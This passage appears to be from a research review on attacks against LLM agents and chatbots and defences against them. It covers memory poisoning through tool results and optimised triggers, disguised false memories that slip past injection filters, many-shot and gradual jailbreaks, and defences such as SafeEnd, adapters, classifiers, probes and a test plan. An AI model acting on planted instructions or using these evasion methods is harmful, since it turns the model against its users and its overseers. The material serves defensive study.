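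The researchers added a hostile instruction to one tool result in the first task and did not interfere again. The instruction had a different goal in each field, such as transferring a small sum of money or recommending a particular hotel. They counted only what happened in later sessions, where the instruction could act only through memory. The model was GPT-5.6-Luna, which also ran the memory software and judged the results.

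The 93 single-field trajectories contain 709 tasks after the first. With A-MEM, the instruction came back into the context in 89.84% of these, or 637 tasks. The agent acted on it in 23.39% of those 637, or 149 tasks. The share of all later tasks affected is therefore:

0.8984 × 0.2339 = 0.21, or 21%

The multiplication is exact because both rates come from the same runs.

| System | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it returned the instruction | Acted on, when returned | Acted on, all later tasks | Runs affected at least once |
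|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Graphiti and Mem0 are both below 8%, for different reasons. Graphiti nearly always stored the instruction but returned it in only a third of later tasks. Mem0 failed to store the instruction in about four out of ten runs. When it succeeded, it seems to have returned the instruction in most later tasks, but the agent acted on it less often than with the other systems, which may be because extraction turned a command into a milder statement.

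The last two columns show how concentrated the harmful actions were in particular runs. With Letta, the agent acted on the instruction in 15.3% of later tasks, but only 16.7% of runs included any such task, so in those runs it probably acted on the instruction in nearly every later task. Graphiti had fewer harmful actions, spread over more runs.

A-MEM's retrieval rate was high partly because it had stored so little. Most of the sequences are short, and in 413 of the 709 later tasks A-MEM held at most five notes, so its retrieval limit of five excluded none of them.

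The researchers then had another model rewrite the instruction to suit each memory system, using feedback from a separate practice environment. The share of later tasks affected rose to 46% for Letta, 44% for A-MEM, 30% for Memora and 21% for Mem0. Letta returned the new version only slightly more often than the old one, but the agent acted on it in 64% of those cases, up from 24%. Graphiti's share rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%, and it again had the lowest rate when the researchers tried the rewritten instructions on each of three other models.

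In a separate test after long chat histories, agents using Graphiti correctly answered 70% of questions about the earlier conversations, compared with 77% for A-MEM and 64% for Mem0. Graphiti's resistance to the planted instruction was therefore not due to a general failure to remember.

### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways a memory system can return a planted instruction. In persistence, the system returns an entry that it wrote or changed in the session where the instruction arrived. In propagation, it returns an entry that it created or rewrote in a later session and that also contains the instruction.

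With A-MEM, 60% of the tasks in which the instruction came back involved only original entries, 8% involved only copies, and 32% involved both. A copy can arise when the agent carries out the instruction and the record of that action becomes a new memory. These systems weren't saving old entries again, because the benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session.

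Deleting the original entry may therefore not be enough. In about 40% of the A-MEM tasks where the system retrieved the instruction, it retrieved at least one copy, with or without the original. After the rewriting, that share rose to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries carrying the same instruction make it look like an established requirement. The copies could also be a result of obedience, because an agent that follows the instruction more often leaves more records of doing so.

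### Planting after 50 harmless sessions

Real assistants may have months of stored conversations before they read a hostile document. To imitate this, the researchers loaded the memory with chats from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories. Each history had about 48 sessions and 500 messages. The hostile instruction appeared in the first task after the history.

The fair comparison is with the same mixed sequences run without a history. A-MEM's rate was already much lower in those runs (8.24%) than in the single-field runs (21%), partly because most tasks were outside the field the instruction targeted.

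| System | Returned, no history | Returned, with history | Acted on, no history | Acted on, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.44% | 5.32% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.73% | 1.54% |

Every rate fell. For A-MEM and Memora, the drop came from retrieval, since the agent acted on the instruction about as often as before once the instruction was in the context. A memory system returns only a limited number of entries, and many more were now competing with the planted one.

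With the history, Letta's agent also never acted on the instruction, even in the 7.9% of tasks where some trace of it came back. Without the history, it had done so about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory and how it summarises new material. Without a history, Letta's rate had stayed at around 15% however many tasks had passed, while the other four systems' rates declined. An instruction that enters core memory early apparently stays there, but one that arrives late may never get in. This fits a test of the rewritten instruction, in which planting it halfway through a single-field sequence instead of at the start cut Letta's rate from 46% to 7%.

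A large volume of stored text can therefore crowd out a planted entry. In some models, flooding a single prompt with harmless text instead weakens refusals. The effects differ because stored text mostly stays outside the context, and only the few entries the system retrieves can affect the answer.

However, crowding out protects only partially. With Memora and a full history, the agent still acted on the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

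It may also fail when an attacker can predict the user's requests. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) added three false memories for each of 120 questions, worded to resemble the question. A false memory ranked first every time, even though each search also covered about 250 genuine entries. In MemoryDojo, by contrast, the requests were often unrelated to the planted instruction.

### Surviving extraction and consolidation

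An attacker can also make retrieval of a planted entry depend on a trigger, a short phrase in a later request. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such entries survive the memory software. It compared plain storage, which keeps text as it arrived, with three systems that extract and rewrite it. AgentPoison and MINJA are earlier attacks. The table gives attack success rates for a personal assistant, measured on requests that contained the trigger or that the attack was written for.

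| Attack | Plain storage | A-MEM | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

Extraction stopped the earlier attacks without any security check. The software dropped a trigger that seemed irrelevant, stored the trigger and the false claim as separate facts, or reworded the trigger so that it no longer matched. MemPoison succeeded because it optimised the trigger and tied it to the claim, so the software tended to keep the two together. Tests that use only crude entries may therefore overstate how much protection extraction provides.

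The planted entry in this attack was also hard to crowd out. It ranked first in more than 95% of triggered requests as the number of harmless records grew from 1,000 to 7,000.

After the planting, the researchers ran up to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, which is a short time for an assistant in daily use. During these rounds, the software maintained its memories in one of three ways. Consolidation merges and summarises related entries, updating revises old entries using new ones, and forgetting removes entries that seem unimportant. Between 10 and 40 rounds, the attack success rate fell from 96% to 92% under consolidation, from 96% to 95% under updating and from 95% to 90% under forgetting. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% to 81% under consolidation, so merging damaged the genuine memories more than the planted one.

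A test on Hermes, an open-source agent, showed that the attack's success depends heavily on which model does the saving. Claude Opus 4.6 stored a harmful medical recommendation in only 20% of attempts, and the whole attack succeeded 12% of the time. In the main experiments, where separate memory software did the saving and Claude only answered, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. *Hidden in Memory* had found a similar gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely saved harmful working habits but often acted on them once they were stored.

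### Four ways into memory

The design of an agent also affects how easily an entry gets written. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identified four write channels:

- Outside text directly tells the agent to remember something.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the agent judges the planted text useful.
- Compaction carries the planted text into a lasting summary.
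- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step the attacker added.

They traced these channels to nine weaknesses, such as vague rules about what to save and the lack of any check before saving. Another is that compaction often starts when the context reaches a certain length, so an attacker who controls how much text arrives can influence when a memory gets written.

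The researchers built 3,240 attack cases and tested Hermes and OpenClaw, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In the paper, "attack success" means only that the system stored the hostile content. Averaged over attack types, Hermes stored it in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. In a follow-up session on a related subject, stored entries affected Hermes 65% of the time and OpenClaw 17%. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

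Both agents ran the same model, so the gap probably comes from their memory designs. Hermes saves more freely, with a write rate of 64.5% for false statements presented as ordinary facts, compared with 8.3% for OpenClaw. Hermes also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. For email, Slack and web pages, the tests simplified delivery by giving the agent the hostile text in a labelled block next to the request, not through its tools.

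Dash and colleagues also tested four existing defences against prompt injection. The last two columns separate attacks that contain an explicit instruction or another visible pattern from attacks that read like ordinary information.

| Defence | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Visible attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
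| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |

Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of disguised attacks to 46.7%, but it then flagged 5.3% of harmless text. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, got slightly worse when the researchers adapted it. These defences look for instructions, and a false fact may not contain any.

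### Screening and ranking memories

Karunanidhi found the same limit in a memory product that his company develops. Its write filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a standard test but none of the 360 false memories. With those memories in place, the assistant's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, although they made up only 1.2% of the stored text. A false statement about how many playlists a user has looks like a true one, so a filter would need the correct number to tell them apart.

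Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *MemPoison*, report that checks at the write step can often stop records that are harmful by themselves. These checks miss records that become harmful only when the system retrieves them together or when a later trigger activates them.

Karunanidhi's product also ranked memories by source. Leaving out some smaller terms, each memory's score was:

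score = a × similarity to the request + b × trust in the source

Trust was 0 for outside sources such as web pages and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An outside memory therefore outranked one from the user's conversations only if its similarity was higher by more than 0.7 × b / a, or 0.175 with the product's original settings (a = 0.60, b = 0.15). The false memories' similarity was higher by about 0.32, so the ranking made no measurable difference.

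Changing the settings to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35 widened the margin to 0.54, and accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 47.5%. But the new settings shut out nearly all outside material, true or false. When Karunanidhi removed the false memories and labelled the genuine evidence as coming from outside, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. He concludes that no setting of b would work. He tested only two, so his conclusion rests mainly on the argument that an attacker's possible advantage is about as large as the normal spread in similarity. He proposes limiting how many retrieved memories can come from outside sources, but had not built this.

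Any ranking by source depends on correct source labels. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that when an agent reads a web page and writes a note about it in its own words, the note can look as if it originated with the agent. Unit 42's travel assistant had failed in much the same way when a summary carried hostile text into the next session's instructions. The safeguard in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the source in the platform's records, outside the text the model rewrites, and checks it before the agent acts.

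### Shadow memory

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on AgentLAB, used a second memory as a defence in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*. While the agent works, a small separate model keeps a short record, hidden from the agent, of facts that matter for security, such as the user's purpose or the confidential status of a file. Before each tool call, the same model reads this record and approves or blocks the call.

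In tool chaining, a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. The defence reduced the success rate of these attacks from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. A version trained to judge the full history let 16.7% of attacks through, completed only 77.8% of harmless tasks and used nearly twice as many tokens. Keeping a short security record, as the defence does, may therefore work better than rereading the full history. However, the test set had at most 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks, so 94.4% means 17 out of 18.

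The training was essential. Without it, the defence blocked every attack and every harmless task.

An adaptive attacker who knew the design but could not see the record succeeded 12.5% of the time. A stronger attacking agent that could read the record after each rejection succeeded 25% of the time. In one such success, the attacker gave plausible explanations that nothing in the agent's history could contradict. Karunanidhi's filter had failed for a similar reason, since neither system could check claims against the outside world.

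These results cover only attacks within a single task. Wang and colleagues explicitly excluded memory poisoning from their tests, so it is unclear how well a shadow memory would handle a false entry from an earlier session.

### What safeguards cost without an attack

Most memories are harmless, so even a small error rate in a defence can affect many conversations. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences without attacks, using 255 questions about five long conversations and repeating each test three times. None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Running all four together added 4.5% to the number of tokens.

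A defence that used a model to check each turn before saving it blocked 0.4% of turns. Another checked each memory after retrieval and dropped 2.2%. The system retrieved ten memories for every question, so these drops affected 14.9% of questions. In a blind review of 50 dropped memories, only two contained anything that justified dropping them. The model had judged each memory as a short piece of text, without the question or the conversation the memory came from.

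The other two defences, a filter for suspicious phrases and a check on each turn's source, never blocked anything. The source check could not have done so, because the software treated every turn as the user's own. The check appeared to have no downside, but this is weak evidence that it would have none in an assistant that also reads web pages and email.

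## Defences for long sessions, 2025–2026

Safeguards on stored memory do little against text that arrives and takes effect within one session. Defences against such text can act in the prompt, in the model or around the model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides them into six stages, from safety training to a final check on each exchange. Defences in the prompt are the easiest to deploy, since anyone who runs a product can add a sentence to its prompt.

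### Safety instructions and distance

A safety instruction usually goes in the system prompt, so it gets farther from the user's latest request as the session grows. Lowet and Kurzeja tested the effect of this distance by placing up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the instruction and the jailbreak. The instruction became less effective as the padding grew, until including it was worse than having no instruction.

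Padding also affected the model when it had no safety instruction. Qwen3.5-4B resisted the jailbreak 44.8% of the time without padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with 65,536. A defender who tests at only one length, without an undefended comparison, could therefore mistake the effect of padding for an effect of the defence.

The test covered only two versions of one jailbreak. Lowet and Kurzeja left out three others because padding changed the undefended model's results too much for a clear comparison. They always put the instruction before the padding, so the test doesn't show whether repeating it near the request would have helped. Anthropic's successful 2024 defence included a reminder after the prompt, which suggests that repeating the instruction there might have helped.

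### SafeEnd

SafeEnd, from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026), adds one fixed example after the user's message, consisting of a harmful question and a short refusal. The table shows how the example's position changed the attack success rate for HarmBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Position of the refusal example | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
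| No example | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0% |

Earlier defences that placed refusals before the attack probably did so little because of that position. In the same study, inserting ten refusal examples into the prompt reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks only to 55%.

The researchers tested four attacks and two sets of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Llama, the defence reduced the average success rate across the eight combinations of attack and request set from 76.7% to 2.3%. (The paper's text gives 2.8%, but the eight results in its table average 2.3%.) The two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, had a 0% success rate on every model with the defence, although Crescendo had reached 100% on GPT-4o without it. These uniform zeros are surprising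 because the defence adds only a single example, and an independent replication would be valuable.

The researchers explain the effect by comparing in-context learning to fine-tuning. They propose that each harmful example moves the model's activations for the request away from the region associated with refusal, and that the safe example moves them back. The first claim fits their measurements, in which the activations drifted steadily as the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16. The second is harder to accept as stated, because these models process text in order. An example placed after the request can't change the activations already computed for it and can only influence what the model writes next.

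SafeEnd kept the many-shot success rate at around 4% or less on four models as the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples. However, the study reports average prompt lengths of only 1,647 to 5,330 tokens, mostly for models outside its main tests. With 256 examples, the DeepSeek-V3 average of 4,357 tokens would leave only 17 tokens per example, so these averages probably come from much shorter attacks. They therefore don't show how well SafeEnd works in a context of 100,000 tokens, and the study did not test it against long harmless padding.

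The paper is also inconsistent about the number of examples in its main results. It labels them as 32-example attacks and gives a success rate of 39.5% for Qwen without a defence, but in the length test Qwen's rate was 22.0% with 32 examples and 39.5% with 256. The main results may therefore show the worst case over several lengths.

SafeEnd had small side effects in tests. It added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 examples, and Llama's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Two of those tests used long documents, and scores on them fell by less than half a point. Over-refusal rose by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model and test. MUSE, a defence that retrains the model, raised Llama's over-refusal on one test from 9% to 28%. The over-refusal tests use individual questions, so they don't measure whether SafeEnd causes more refusals late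 in a long harmless session.

The researchers did not design an attack specifically against SafeEnd, and they leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. The example is fixed and public, and an attacker who knows about it might find a way to make the model ignore it.

### Training against many-shot attacks

Extra training avoids the need for a reminder in every prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery tested it alone and with a second defence, which strips genuine role markers from the user's text. The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate under the longest attacks, which had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful questions.

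| Test questions | No defence | Markers stripped | Extra training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Stripping the markers was enough for harmful questions but not for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping worked partly because this small model couldn't understand the imitation labels that attackers then have to use. The result may not carry over to larger models, which might understand them. Training doesn't depend on this weakness and also works for open models, where no host can clean the input.

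The researchers say training worked better for them than for Anthropic because half of their attack examples used imitation labels. Without these labels, the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set. The study doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the longer attacks in the training data.

Training had few measurable drawbacks. Over-refusal fell, and the model's score on a test of conversation fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. But in long harmless conversations, two judging models rated the original model's replies better in 52% to 59% of comparisons and the trained model's better in only 18% to 23%. The trained model's replies were still appropriate, but they contained less explanation and fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied harmless training data would reduce this difference.

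They used a context window of 8,192 tokens, so the near-perfect results are weak evidence of how well the defence would work on the 100,000-token prompts that many current models accept. They also tested only many-shot attacks, and training on fake conversations may not help against gradual escalation or harmless padding.

### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice conversations and short stories showing an AI acting on the principles in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. As a defence, they used these documents to train a small addition to a model, without using any jailbreaks or harmful requests in training. The addition was either a low-rank adapter, which slightly changes some of the model's weights, or a steering addition, which changes its activations at every token by an amount that depends on the text.

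The researchers also trained a matching addition on documents that discussed careful work but contained no ethical principles. This second addition made the model easier to jailbreak in most tests, probably because training on synthetic text disturbed the model's existing safety behaviour. Subtracting it from the first addition should remove their shared effects of style and format. The researchers call the result a constitutional adapter.

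The additions trained on the constitution kept their effect with up to 65,536 tokens of padding, with or without the subtraction. Padding doesn't push these additions farther from the request, because they act at every token. The simpler method of adding a refusal direction also kept its effect under padding, but it was much less effective against multi-turn attacks. The next table shows how many percentage points each defence lowered the attack success rate by on Qwen3.5-4B. The figures for trained additions are averages over three training runs.

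| Defence | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Refusal direction | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Low-rank adapter, constitution only | 10.6 | 18.0 |
| Steering addition, constitution only | 12.9 | 18.6 |
| Low-rank adapter, with subtraction | 23.9 | 36.2 |
| Steering addition, with subtraction | 15.3 | 44.0 |

The constitution alone cut the success rate of the two attacks by about 15 points on average, and adding the subtraction brought the cut to about 30. Without a defence, Crescendo had succeeded on 99.2% of requests and ActorAttack (an earlier name for ActorBreaker) on 95.0%, so about two thirds of the attacks still worked against the best versions. Results also varied between training runs. The steering addition with subtraction cut Crescendo's success rate by 3.5 points in one run and 28.2 in another.

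On tests of harmless requests that look harmful, the adapters increased refusals by 10 to 18 points. They had little effect on general knowledge or mathematics but made the model worse at programming and tool use, which matters especially for agents. A provider can adjust an adapter's strength while the model is running, so it could limit these side effects for most users by using a weak setting by default and a stronger one in sessions where a monitor has found signs of abuse.

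All four models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, and the effects were generally smaller and less consistent on the three models other than Qwen. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who could optimise against the adapter's internals. They expect adapters to add less to models that already have constitutional training. The padding and multi-turn tests were separate, and Crescendo conversations had at most ten turns, so it is still unknown how well an adapter resists gradual escalation late in a very long session.

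### Classifiers that read the conversation

A separate classifier can stop a harmful answer after the model's own refusals have failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two such classifiers, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One checks the input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. According to the paper, the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. This is plausible because the classifier can detect a plainly harmful answer without recognising the attack that produced it.

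An answer can also look harmless by itself, for example if the model has agreed to use code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the whole conversation. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training. Human testers then found only one universal attack, meaning a method that works on many different harmful requests, and finding it took 100 hours.

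An exchange classifier is a natural defence against Crescendo, but it has to process long inputs because it reads the whole conversation. The 100-hour result is evidence of resistance to skilled attackers, though it doesn't show how detection changes as a conversation gets longer.

### Classifiers on long inputs

Most openly available classifiers get worse on long inputs. *LongGuard* found that harmless text diluted harmful passages, but the size of the effect varied widely between classifiers. As inputs grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, the share of unsafe passages caught fell from 86% to 0.1% for WildGuard, but only from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. Tests on short inputs would show almost no difference between the two.

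When the filler came from real chatbot conversations, average detection by six classifiers also fell, from 68.7% to 27.3% over the same range of lengths.

They tested two remedies that require no retraining. One splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each piece separately and flags the whole text if any piece is unsafe. The other sharpens attention in the heads that best pick out unsafe text, much as Hu and colleagues did in chat models. Both use settings chosen by input length, and neither can overturn an unsafe verdict from the ordinary check. The table gives averages for six classifiers. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses unsafe text or flags safe text.

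| Test | Measure | Unchanged | In pieces | Sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passages in Wikipedia text | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot attacks | Share caught | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Harmful requests in long harmless text | Share caught | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Long model answers, first set | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long model answers, second set | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

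The perfect score on many-shot attacks doesn't account for false alarms, because that test contained no safe texts. One of the six classifiers at first scored only 10.6%, because the examples in the attack disrupted its output format and the researchers' software couldn't read 88% of its verdicts. A classifier is often a language model too, so planted text can affect it as well as the model it protects.

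Checking in pieces has two main drawbacks. If a text passes the ordinary check, the classifier has to read it all again, which at least doubles the work. False alarms can also add up. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, a harmless text of 64 pieces has a 27% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.995^64). The F1 scores include such errors and still improved on average, but one of the more robust classifiers gained almost nothing.

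Checking a conversation in small pieces can also miss harm that depends on the whole, because an exchange classifier needs earlier turns to classify the latest answer correctly. A defender may need to check both the pieces, to find buried passages, and the full conversation, to detect gradual attacks.

Detectors that read a model's activations need less compute but have similar problems with length. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested a filter that compares each prompt with 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, once using the model's activations and once using a small text-matching model. On harmful content, the activation score fell from 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for prompts above 1,000 tokens. Guessing would score 0.5.

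One reason was that all the reference examples were short, and activations change with length whether or not a prompt is harmful. Using longer reference examples for longer prompts raised the score to 0.722. Scoring the prompt at every 256th token and averaging the two highest values raised it to 0.828. With the longer references, the combined filter reached 0.886, up from 0.721.

The test covered two models with about 4 billion parameters. The long prompts contained harmful material throughout, and the text-matching model did well despite reading only the first 256 tokens. It would have missed a harmful request that appeared only after those tokens.

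In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the same weakness in existing probes for detecting misuse, which performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. New designs handled long inputs better, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations. The team tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, including adaptive ones, and got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing the probes with a language model used as a classifier. Google drew on this work for the probes it now uses in Gemini.

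### Limiting, shortening and restarting

The operator can also control what enters the context, for example by stripping role markers or rejecting forged replies. Software can limit how much of a web page or file an agent reads at once, though an agent that needs the whole document would perform worse.

Shortening a session helps only if the relevant text remains, as it did when *LongGuard* hid the filler from classifiers. The same may apply to chat models, since a summary that drops a safety rule or the user's suspicious early messages could make the session less safe. The software can reload fixed rules after each summary, but it can't easily identify which early messages will matter later.

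Restarting the session removes everything planted in the context except what the system saved to memory. The studies of defences described here did not test whether a restart restores the original refusal rate. A restart would also help a patient attacker, because an exchange classifier would no longer see the earlier turns. A service could avoid this by keeping a security log outside the model's context and letting the classifier read it in the new session. Users would still lose some work in progress, so restarting suits a chatbot better than an agent halfway through a long task.

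### A test plan for defenders

A useful test has to separate the effects of length, type of text and position. The simplest approach is to start from one ordinary setting, such as a related 10,000-token document with the request at the end, and change one factor at a time.

| Factor | Values to compare |
|---|---|
| Length | No added text, 1,000 tokens, 10,000, 100,000, close to the model's limit |
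| Type of text | Random words, unrelated document, related document, harmless questions with answers, real session history |
| Position of the request | Start, middle, end |

This takes 11 conditions, while testing every combination would take 61. The smaller test could miss effects that appear only when factors are combined, which may be why Kim and colleagues disagreed with Shah and colleagues about unrelated text. A defender could therefore start with the 11 conditions, then combine the factors that had the largest effects.

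Each condition needs one run with the defence and one without, using the same requests. Mia and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how much it adds to the model's own refusals. The defender should record both the non-refusal rate and the attack success rate.

Measured rates are also more precise with more requests. A measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 requests and about 5 with 400. Even if none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which may be too high for a service with millions of users.

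The defender should test harmless requests, including some that merely look dangerous, under the same conditions. Testing over-refusal only on short prompts would miss a defence that makes the model refuse ordinary work after 50,000 tokens. The defender should also measure the quality of the answers.

For an agent, the test should record tool calls and memory entries as well as the final reply. Mia and colleagues also point out that an agent may incur a defence's overhead at every step. In the SafeEnd study, the slowest defence added 7.5 seconds to one answer. Over a 200-step task, that delay would add up to 25 minutes, compared with 10 seconds for SafeEnd.

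The test should end with adaptive attacks by both skilled people and software. The attackers should try both single long prompts and gradual conversations. The defender should test each defence separately and then together, because two defences may stop the same attacks and miss the same ones. Results should state how many attempts the attackers had, because this number strongly affected some success rates in *MT-JailBench*.
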